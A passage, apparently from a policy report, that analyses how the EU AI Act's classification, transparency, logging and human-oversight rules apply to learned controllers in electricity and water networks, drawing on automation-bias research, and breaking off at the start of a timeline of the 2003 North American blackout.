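In its response to the Commission's first consultation on the subject, Eurelectric (2025), the association of the European electricity industry, asked that the class be limited to AI systems that directly affect safety components in electricity supply, leaving out supporting and peripheral algorithms. It argued that a broad reading would add compliance work without adding safety. It also said that the demands for documentation and logging might destroy the business case for some models and delay the development of others, and that companies without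 enough staff might have to shut down useful algorithms.

The last point is a serious one, because removing a tool can also make a network less safe. If a grid company gives up a good wind power forecast because it cannot afford the paperwork, its operators will have worse information the next day. Eurelectric's summary gives no figures, though, and its members would bear the costs. Its argument is also much stronger for a forecast than for a controller. Somebody has to test a main voltage controller, record its limits and train operators to take over from it whether or not the AI Act requires it, so the additional cost of complying ought to be smaller for a controller and the benefit larger.

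Lawmakers can also reduce the burden without changing which systems the duties cover. Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and those that have only just outgrown that category, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Large grid companies may not, but they are better able to handle the full documentation.

A more fundamental alternative is to grade systems by risk instead of sorting them into two groups. In *AI systems in the energy sector* (June 2026), Heymann, Huang and colleagues tried this on six AI systems used in electricity transmission. They answered yes-or-no questions about each system, such as whether its input data are sensitive, whether the model retrains itself and whether its task is critical. They then weighted the answers to reflect a utility's or regulator's priorities and ranked the systems by the results. The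 ranking was fairly stable when they varied the weights. A regulator could set thresholds on such a score and impose stricter duties at each higher one.

Heymann and colleagues' approach would suit the grid examples better than the Commission's, because an outage warning could carry modest duties instead of none. But it would be a poor basis for a fine. Its weights express a policy preference, and a company could reasonably object if a small change in them moved its product into a stricter group. The approach is probably more useful inside a company or a regulator's office, for deciding which systems to examine first.

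### Three systems on European networks

Agrell, in *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application*, describes how DNV, which certifies and tests industrial equipment, tried the test on its own Smart Cable Guard. The product monitors medium-voltage power cables, reporting faults and locating partial discharges, small electrical discharges that reveal weak insulation. Eight specialists in energy, AI, law and assurance worked on the case. Because the product combines machine learning with simpler statistical rules, they first had to decide which parts were AI systems, and they found two AI elements.

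They then concluded that using the product's data does not directly put life, health, safety or property at risk, because the product is an advisory tool, and placed it in the Act's "transparency" class. Agrell adds that this classification depends on the advisory use, and that predictive maintenance tools for critical infrastructure will generally be classified according to how companies use them.

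DNV's conclusion that its product is not high-risk still looks defensible, although DNV was judging its own product and did so before the draft guidelines and the amendment existed. The Commission excludes a similar tool for gas pipelines, and protection relays on a power line will disconnect a failed cable whether or not the monitor noticed the weakness. DNV's reason, that the tool is advisory, is less secure because it depends on what people do with the output. The draft's second safety function covers AI that detects a need for maintenance where neglecting it could directly endanger the infrastructure and people. If a grid company stopped its regular cable inspections and relied on the monitor alone, the monitor would be much closer to that function. The choice of the transparency class is also puzzling, because its disclosure duties concern matters such as marking AI-generated content,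 and Agrell does not say which of them would apply to a cable monitor. A system outside the high-risk class may have no duties of this kind.

Dutch road authorities have installed traffic lights that exchange data with vehicles and navigation apps and can give priority to emergency vehicles. They closely resemble the European Commission's example of an Intelligent Traffic Control System, which recognises traffic, decides which road users go first and tells drivers how long a light will stay red. An installation is high-risk under the Commission's example if it uses a model that infers its decisions from data and the road authority is a designated critical entity. Software that only follows rules written by engineers is probably not an AI system, in which case the high-risk rules do not apply.

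Google's Green Light, which the company has run with Hamburg and other cities, analyses driving data and recommends new timings for existing traffic lights. The city's engineers decide whether to apply them. Going by the Commission's analytics example, Green Light is probably not high-risk, because the software triggers no change itself. But its recommendations are specific, so a rule based on the content of the output could make it high-risk. The danger is smaller than with live control, because engineers have time to study a proposed timing plan before they use it, and the signal equipment still prevents conflicting greens. Excluding Green Light therefore seems reasonable, although the Commission's stated reason would also exclude riskier software.

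### Systems already on the market

The broadest exemption depends on when a system was introduced, not on what it does. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For critical infrastructure, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the exemption as covering systems in use before that date.

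According to recital 39 of the amendment, the exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling the same model without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sells a single pressure controller in November 2027 could still be installing identical ones ten years later, and those customers would have no right under Article 13 to instructions for use.

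As an exception, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A traffic-light controller that a city's road department has used since 2025 would therefore come under the rules, while a private grid company could keep an equally old voltage controller outside them indefinitely. The position of many utilities is less clear, because a city-owned water company is not necessarily a public authority and the amendment does not settle the question.

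Retraining makes the exemption hard to apply to learned controllers. As companies connect wind farms, batteries and data centres, the grid changes and a model trained on past data gradually becomes less suitable, so its provider will want to retrain it. Retraining keeps the software's structure but can change every decision it makes. Neither the amended article nor recital 39 specifies whether this is a significant change in design. If it is, most learned controllers will lose the exemption within a few years. If it is not, a controller could stay exempt while behaving quite differently from the model that originally qualified. Eurelectric had asked the Commission to clarify a related term in the Act, "substantial modification", and providers need both terms clarified.

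The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A provider that wants to add a clearer display of the model's uncertainty, or a check for unfamiliar input, might hesitate if the improvement would bring the whole system under the Act. The legislators presumably accepted this to avoid forcing companies to rebuild working equipment. As a result, operators may end up using some of the least transparent controllers the longest.

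### Smaller companies, machinery and nuclear plants

Article 6(1b) concerns what counts as a safety component, not who uses it, so it does not extend the duties to systems at companies that no member state has designated as critical entities.

Excluding small utilities is harder to justify when many of them buy the same learned controller from one vendor. The usual defence is that a small utility's failure affects few people, but copies of the same model may all make the same mistake during the same unusual cold spell. Programmed controllers that each company has set up for its own network tend to fail in different ways. Utilities that are each too small for designation might together supply as many people as a large one.

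The 2026 amendment also moved the EU's machinery law to a section of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. A motor-driven pump is machinery, so these articles may not apply directly to a learned safety component that a manufacturer builds into one. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028. But the provisions it must reflect do not include the deployer's obligations. The EU's legislators also did not explain which rules apply when the pump's AI is at the same time a safety component of a water network under Annex III. Their rule on such overlaps mentions only the product laws in the other section of Annex I.

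The exclusion for nuclear power has an uncertain boundary. An AI system that adjusts a reactor's control rods would be outside Annex III, point 2, while one that protects the equipment connecting the power station to the grid could be inside it. The European Commission writes that AI deployed within nuclear power plants is not covered, but that safety components in a plant's electricity components could be. A learned voltage controller for the plant's generator seems to fit both descriptions. If its failure could affect the reactor, nuclear regulators would examine it either way, but their safety rules need not give operators the same information or means of stopping it as the Act does.

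## What the provider must tell the people who run the system

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk controller to give information to the company that uses it. Under paragraph 1, the provider must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, and paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of those instructions.

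The provider owes this information to the deployer, which is a company, not to the operators on shift. A provider can satisfy paragraph 2 by sending a file to the deployer's engineering department. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article requires anyone to put the instructions in the control room.

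The instructions also shape what the deployer must watch for. Article 26(5), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the provider leaves a type of failure out of the instructions, the deployer could arguably comply with this rule without looking for it.

### The instructions, item by item

Suppose a grid company buys a learned voltage controller, which adjusts transformers and batteries across a region to keep the voltage within its permitted band. The left column below follows paragraph 3 in the European Commission's consolidated text. The other columns are illustrations.

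| Item in Article 13(3) | Possible entry for the voltage controller | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Name, address, support number | During a failure, if somebody answers |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Keeps the region's voltage within 5% of its nominal value | Before |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what affects them | Test results; lower accuracy on sunny days with little demand | Before |
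| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks | Two main lines out of service at once | Before, and during if operators recognise the situation |
| (b)(iv) Explanation features, where applicable | A screen that ranks the measurements behind a command | During and after |
| (b)(v) Performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate | None, since nobody uses the controller on people | Not at all |
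| (b)(vi) Input specifications or information on data sets, when appropriate | Voltage at 200 substations, no older than ten seconds | Before |
| (b)(vii) Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The meaning of each command and status light | Before and during |
| (c) Changes planned in advance, if any | Retraining every three months | Before, and after when engineers look for a cause |
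| (d) Human oversight measures | How to take over a transformer manually or halt the controller | During |
| (e) Hardware, lifetime, maintenance and updates | One server, ten years, monthly updates | Before |
| (f) How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | File format and viewing software | Mostly after |

Most of these entries help while the company is choosing a product, writing procedures or training its staff. Those that could guide an operator during a failure are mainly the explanation features, the information for interpreting the output and the oversight measures. The Act requires the first two only "where applicable".

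The declared purpose also helps decide whether a system is high-risk, so a vendor has a reason to write that its controller only reduces energy losses. But the operator needs to know which voltage limits the controller is supposed to respect.

An accuracy figure can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the voltage stayed within its band in 99.9% of ten-minute intervals during tests. Over a year, the remaining 0.1% would come to about nine hours. Those hours may do little harm if they are scattered, but the company has a serious problem if they all fall on one winter night. Article 13 leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the Act contains none for infrastructure.

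The items on circumstances come closest to describing how the controller fails. The accuracy item covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the risk item covers those that are "known or foreseeable". On a literal reading, a provider could leave a circumstance out of the accuracy item if it was foreseeable but nobody had yet observed it. This is probably a drafting accident, since the same circumstance would often belong under the risk item anyway. More importantly, the risk item covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not damage to property or loss of supply. A provider therefore need not list a situation there if it would only damage transformers, even though danger to property can make a system a safety component.

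A provider can give the range of conditions in a learned controller's training data, so that the company knows when the controller is operating outside that range, even though no provider can list every situation the data lacks. Paragraph 3 does not clearly require this. It requires specifications of the input data "or" other relevant information about the data sets, and only when appropriate, so a provider could describe the sensors the controller needs without saying how cold the coldest day in its training data was.

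Companies will want to retrain their controllers, so the Act's treatment of planned changes matters. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that plans its retraining from the start can therefore avoid a new assessment, but must describe the plan in the instructions. The instructions might tell the operator, for example, that the controller changes every three months. Article 13 does not require the provider to notify the control room when the controller changes or to explain what the new version does differently.

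### Documents or explanations

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to describe any explanation features a system has, but not to explain any particular action. The words "where applicable" imply that some systems have no such features. A duty to explain individual actions would have to come from paragraph 1, and so depends on what "sufficiently transparent" means.

On the lenient reading, good documents and a legible display are enough. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that a draft of the Act arguably imposes no duty of explainability, even for high-risk systems, only a duty to make interpretation possible. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds that the Act sets no tangible threshold for transparency and does not refer to explainability. The claim about explainability is a little too strong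 for the final text, which mentions information "relevant to explain" a system's output.

Article 86 gives the lenient reading only weak further support. It entitles people affected by certain decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, to an explanation, but exempts critical infrastructure. The legislators evidently said so when they wanted individual decisions explained. But Article 86 protects people outside the company, so the exemption shows little about what operators inside it need.

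The strict reading goes back to the first proposal. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) describes the explainability in paragraph 1 as "user-empowering", because a supervisor must interpret an output correctly before deciding whether to disregard, override or reverse it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) finds that Articles 13 and 14 seem to require both explanations that exist before anyone runs the system, such as instructions for use, and explanations created after a decision.

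This argument has weakened since then. The draft quoted in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* would have required that supervisors be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Article 14 now requires only that they be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It also refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that a provider need not invent new ones.

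The structure of Article 13 still counts against the lenient reading that documents alone can satisfy paragraph 1. Paragraph 1 covers how the provider designs the system, and paragraph 2 covers the documents that come with it, so paragraph 1 would add almost nothing if documents were enough. Paragraph 1 also ties the degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3, which include the deployer's obligation to suspend a system when the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. A deployer can hardly do this if a failing controller looks the same on the screen as a working one.

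The text therefore most plausibly requires some live information about what the controller is doing, but not a reason for every command. A controller that sends a command every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, and nobody could read that many reasons. A display would be more useful to operators if it showed the controller's target, the limits constraining it and whether current conditions lie within its training data. If an advisory tool proposes disconnecting a line only twice a week, it can feasibly give a reason each time, and the operator has time to read it. Until a court or a standard settles the point, the provider of an opaque controller can still defend the lenient reading.

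### How an explanation feature can mislead

A provider that does supply explanations may still give operators the wrong idea. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine two common methods. One of them, SHAP, divides a model's output into a contribution from each input:

output = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

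For a learned pump controller with an average speed of 1,000 revolutions per minute, the contributions might be +60 for low pressure, +30 for the morning peak and −50 for expensive electricity, which gives 1,040. An operator can safely conclude from this that cheaper electricity would make the pump run faster only if the model is additive, meaning that the effect of each input does not depend on the others. In many learned models the inputs interact, so a change in the price also changes the contributions of pressure and time of day. Günther and colleagues show a medical example in which the contribution of age appears to rise with age across similar patients, yet the model's predicted risk for one of them falls when they increase only that patient's age.

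The other method is the counterfactual, which describes a similar situation in which the output would have been different. For the pump, a counterfactual might be that the controller would have kept the speed up if the pressure at one site had been 0.1 bar lower. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model if the counterfactual no longer holds after slight changes to both the actual situation and the hypothetical one.

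Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card", on which the provider states in plain language which conclusions a user may draw and within what range. For SHAP, the provider varies one input for many similar cases and plots the largest and smallest changes in output. If the gap is wide, the user learns that the explanation does not describe how the model behaves. Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13. They tested the idea on loan and medical data, not on physical equipment. A pump controller's situation changes by the second, so the provider would probably have to prepare cards for broad operating conditions, such as a summer night or a cold morning.

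### What stays in the technical documentation

The provider must also write the technical documentation required by Article 11, which is much fuller than the instructions for use. It is meant to show national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) that the system complies, and the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* calls this type of disclosure compliance-oriented. The documentation includes the instructions for use, but Article 13 does not entitle the deployer to the rest.

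Annex IV lists the contents. Operators would have little use for some of them, such as signed test reports. Others would help them to understand a failure:

- how the system interacts with hardware, software and other AI systems that are not part of it
- what the provider designed the system to optimise, and which trade-offs it accepted
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system
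- the relevant changes that the provider has made over the system's life.

The first entry matters most in a control room. For example, a water company might run an AI pump controller alongside separate software that reduces the pumps' power when the grid is short of electricity. The software slows the pumps, the pressure drops, the controller speeds them up, and the software cuts the power further. Both programs are working as designed, but the operator sees the pressure swinging with no alarm from either. An operator who knew that both programs act on the same pumps would find the cause much sooner.

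Some of this can reach the deployer through the risk item in Article 13. That item covers intended use, so the provider would have to list the interaction if it knew or could foresee that the two products together might endanger health or safety. If the swings merely wear out the pumps, the provider need not mention them in the instructions. The item also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That part does not apply here, because misuse means use that departs from the intended purpose, and the water company is using both products as their vendors intended.

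The provider has good reasons not to hand over the whole file. It may contain trade secrets, a detailed description of a grid controller would help an attacker, and operators need short documents. These reasons are weaker for a list of known interactions with other systems, which reveals little about the model itself. The provider will not know every system at every customer's site, so someone at the operating company still has to compare the list with what is installed.

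A company that becomes the provider of a system by turning it into a high-risk one can usually claim information about the system's failure modes. A deployer does not have this right, and the word "failure" does not occur in Article 13. A utility that wants this information should ask for it in the purchase contract.

### What a log can show

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The Act lists specific log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a grid or water controller has to work out which events are relevant.

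A good log for a pump controller would record the time, the sensor readings, the command, the model version and any operator intervention. The log would not contain the reason for a bad command, but after an incident engineers could look for it by running the same version on the recorded readings to find out which of them led to the command.

A log is much less useful during a failure than afterwards. At one command every ten seconds, six months of operation produces about 1.6 million entries. The log helps operators during a failure only if other software reads it in real time and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Article 12 requires the system to record events, but it does not require such an alarm.

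If the system records only the commands it sends, its logs also will not show when the controller failed to send a necessary command. The provider can prevent this by recording sensor readings at fixed intervals and a regular signal that the controller is running, but the article does not specify either.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a network with seasonal demand, because engineers investigating low pressure in January may want to compare it with the previous January. If the controller runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the logs. Article 21 lets authorities request them from the vendor but does not give the utility the same right, so the contract should also cover access to logs.

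### The draft standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are still writing the delayed standards for these duties, with separate parts on logging and transparency. In an earlier project description from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, the first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight together.

The logging part, prEN 18229-1, is further along. It went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after its due date of 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) carries a warning that the document is not yet a European Standard and may change. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the full draft from 90.50 euros.

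The sample contains the table of contents but not the requirements. The draft will cover how providers should identify events worth logging and when to reconsider the choice, with separate clauses on hazardous situations, substantial modifications and monitoring after sale. Another clause, the most relevant to a control room, covers events that help the deployer monitor the system in operation. It takes up less than a page, while the rules for remote biometric identification take up more than two. The draft applies to all sectors, so it is unlikely to specify what a pump or voltage controller should record.

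Part of the technical detail will come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this standard supplies the technical specification, while a European standard connects it to the Act. Neither was final when he wrote in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a listing from an earlier stage, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the finished standard before the duties begin.

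Much less is public about the transparency part, prEN 18229-2. According to the two-sentence abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the committee's work is confidential until the public enquiry, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the standard will require explanations of individual outputs or only better documents. Readings of Article 13 differ on this same point. Meanwhile, providers can consult ISO/IEC 12792, which the AI Standards Hub describes as a taxonomy of the information that different people need about an AI system.

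### An invented instruction sheet

The sheet below, the product and all the figures are invented. The sheet shows roughly what a provider might write on one page for a learned controller that runs the pumps in one city district.

| Instructions for use (invented example) | District pump controller, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Provider | Example Controls; support on weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00 |
| Purpose | Sets the speed of six pumps to hold the district's pressure near 5 bar and above 2.5 bar, so that polluted groundwater cannot enter the mains |
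| Accuracy | Within 0.3 bar of the target in 99.5% of five-minute intervals, in tests on two years of data |
| Lower accuracy | Below −12 °C; when more than four of the forty pressure sensors are out of service |
| Known risks | Pressure may fall below 2.5 bar after a large main bursts |
| Output | A new speed for each pump every ten seconds |
| Explanation | The screen shows the three inputs with the most influence on the latest command |
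| Input data | Pressure at forty sites, time, weather and electricity price; readings no older than 30 seconds |
| Planned changes | Retraining every three months; the provider installs the new version remotely |
| Oversight | Operators can set any pump manually or press Stop, which transfers all pumps to the fallback |
| Hardware and maintenance | One server; ten-year lifetime; annual sensor calibration |
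| Logs | Readings, commands and operator actions; twelve months on the company's server; viewing software included |

This sheet probably meets the requirements of paragraph 3, and in some respects it goes beyond them. Suppose it is 3 a.m. in January and −14 °C outside. The pressure at the far end of the district has fallen from 4.7 to 3.5 bar in twelve minutes, and the controller is slowing one of the pumps. The screen lists the electricity price, the time and the pressure at site 12 as the main influences. At this rate, the pressure will reach 2.5 bar in ten minutes.

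The operator has the sheet at hand and still cannot answer several questions:

- Is the controller making a mistake, or is it reacting to something real, such as a burst main or a faulty sensor? The three influences do not distinguish between these cases.
- What does "lower accuracy" mean at −14 °C? The sheet gives neither the size of the error nor its direction, so the controller might be running the pumps too slowly or too fast.
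- Is any other software acting on the same pumps? The provider's description of interactions is in the technical documentation.
- Did the provider install a new version this week? The sheet gives only the interval between versions.
- How quickly does the fallback take over, and can it restore the pressure in the time left?
- Who can help before eight o'clock?

The provider could easily supply some of these answers, though an operator under pressure may not find or use them. Paragraph 3 sets only a minimum, so the provider can include more than it requires. If tests showed that the controller runs the pumps too slowly in severe cold, the provider could add one line advising operators to switch to manual control when the temperature is below −12 °C and the pressure drops under 4 bar. On this night, that advice would have prompted the operator to act five minutes earlier.

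## Noticing and understanding a failing controller

In the hypothetical January night, the operator had ten minutes to find out why the pressure was falling, and only because somebody was already watching it. Good instructions are useless to an operator who does not know that anything is wrong, so Article 14(4) of the AI Act also covers what the people on shift must be able to notice and understand.

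### What Article 14(4) requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it "are enabled" to do five things. Two concern overriding and halting the system. The other three are:

- (a) to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
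- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says
- (c) to interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools and methods available.

Point (a) matters most for a controller that acts on its own, because it covers both wrong commands and missing ones. Point (b) applies to every high-risk system, particularly those that give people information or recommendations.

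The word "enabled" limits all three points. A provider can argue that it has complied if an attentive operator could have noticed the failure, even if no operator does. Paragraph 1 is stricter because it requires a design that people can oversee "effectively". The aim in paragraph 2, like the risk item in Article 13, covers health, safety and fundamental rights but not damage to equipment.

The five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This could mean that the provider must do more where more is at stake. A leak detector on a rural main might need little more than a status light, while a controller for a whole region's voltage might need a separate alarm and a display of how far conditions have moved from its training data. A provider with a small budget might instead read the phrase as permission to drop a point that costs too much.

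The text fits the first reading better. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use, and does not mention the provider's costs. The duty in paragraph 1 has no proportionality qualifier. But courts often weigh burdens when they assess proportionality, so a provider could still argue that a feature costs too much, and nobody can predict how much weight a court would give that argument.

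Paragraph 3 also lets the provider either build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider could require operators to compare the controller's commands with the pressure readings every fifteen minutes. This measure would cost the provider nothing and depend entirely on human attention.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no comparable rule for critical infrastructure. Article 14 does not specify how many operators must watch a controller, how quickly they should notice a fault or what share of faults they should catch.

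### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, partly because they consider people unreliable. They leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

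Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance which found that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing changes. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, and she asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

Checking the automation's decisions is also hard. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more measurements than a person, and faster, the operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time. Bainbridge concluded that operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable in general. To do this they need to understand the process well, and that understanding fades without practice. The first generation of supervisors learned by running the plant manually, but their successors may never do so.

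She also pointed out that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a water main develops a slow leak. A learned pump controller, working correctly, speeds up the pumps a little each hour to keep the pressure at 5 bar, so no pressure alarm sounds. The operator first sees a problem when the pumps reach full speed and the pressure drops, by which time the leak is large.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with research from the time but does not measure how often operators fail. Control rooms have also changed since 1983. Operators now rarely watch one dial for a whole shift, and a well-designed display can draw attention to a slow trend. Her reasoning still applies to Article 14(4)(a), which makes monitoring a task for people. That requirement will be sound only if the provider reads "enabled" as requiring alarms and displays that automate most of the monitoring.

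*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. Parliament added that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible. The Act's final recitals do not contain this warning.

### Complacency and automation bias

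Psychologists distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency means that people check an automated system too rarely. Automation bias leads them to miss a problem because the system did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without an aid, even though both groups could see the same gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most of the students who had it followed the recommendation.

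These students were beginners, but Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If they are right, an operator can be aware of the bias, as Article 14(4)(b) requires, and still make the error.

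Laux and Ruschemeier list the suspected causes, which include tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for the outcome, training, workload, task complexity, interface design and the social environment. Most of these vary between control rooms and even between shifts. An operator may be alert at ten in the morning with a colleague beside him, but alone at four the next morning with three alarms active.

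People can also trust a system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. In a control room, an operator might switch off a good controller after one odd command. An oversight scheme has to limit this error as well, because the fallback may be worse than the controller.

### Experiments with operators

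The European project best placed to test this with real operators is AI4REALNET, which develops AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include the grid operators TenneT and RTE. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, published the project's report on the year to September 2025 as *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The report describes an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, simulators for tests with people, software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and user experience. It gives no results from experiments with operators.

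The project's measures are incomplete because a good score for trust does not show good oversight. An operator who trusts a tool and finds it pleasant to use may be less likely to catch its mistakes. The project could use its failure scenarios to count how many wrong recommendations operators reject, which would be more useful than a questionnaire to a provider trying to comply with Article 14.

Control rooms have little experience with such tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a 2025 paper from the same project by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission grid. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with evidence for and against each, and leaves them in full control. Because there is no single recommendation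 to accept or reject, Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect operators neither to follow the tool blindly nor to ignore it. This is plausible, but it is the reasoning behind the design, and only a test with some bad plans among the options could confirm it.

*Analyzing operator states and the impact of AI-enhanced decision support in control rooms* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 47 participants dealt with disturbances in a simulated chemical plant, some of them with an AI tool that helped them choose what to do. The researchers collected eye-tracking data, smartwatch readings, process logs and questionnaires, and reported lower perceived workload and better awareness of the situation with the tool. These results support the case for giving operators such help, but the study mainly measured the effects of useful advice and provides much less evidence on whether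 people notice when the advice is wrong.

A longer record of use also matters, because an afternoon in a simulator cannot show how closely an operator will check a controller that has been right every day for two years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. It reviews the study by Abbas and colleagues, and many of the other papers it reviews concern medicine.

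For wrong output, the closest equivalents are older experiments with pilots, who also supervise reliable automation and must act quickly when it fails. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a flight simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots. In one event, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Pilots also missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. Many later remembered signs of a fire that had not been there, so an investigator could not have relied on their accounts. The sample was small, and the pilots flew without the second crew member who would normally check the instruments.

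Medicine offers larger effects and more recent data. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20% of cases, and even the most experienced in only about 46%. A radiologist sees one still image and has no stream of alarms to deal with, so the numbers do not carry over to a pump or a power line, though the direction of the effect probably does.

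### Whether explanations help

The most direct test with professionals does not support the assumption in Article 14(4)(c) that operators who can interpret an output will judge it better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and 9.1 points lower when those predictions came with an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The difference was not statistically significant, even though some of the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the lungs.

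Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Online participants solved mazes with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the answer much quicker to check, for instance by drawing the path. They had little effect when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

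The invented pump controller lists the three inputs that most influenced its latest command, but the operator still has to check separately whether the command is right. A display that put the pressure predicted by a simple hydraulic model next to the measured pressure would let the operator see a disagreement at a glance. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends adapting the language of explanations to the reader, moving from general to specific detail, and using counterfactuals. Clear language will help operators read an explanation, but neither experiment suggests that reading it is enough to find the mistake.

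### When the alarm stopped on 14 August 2003

Bainbridge's question about who would notice a failed alarm was answered in practice twenty years later, in a system that involved no AI. The North American blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio, in the network of the electricity company FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon in its final report (2004). All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

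| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalls. Nobody in the room notices. |
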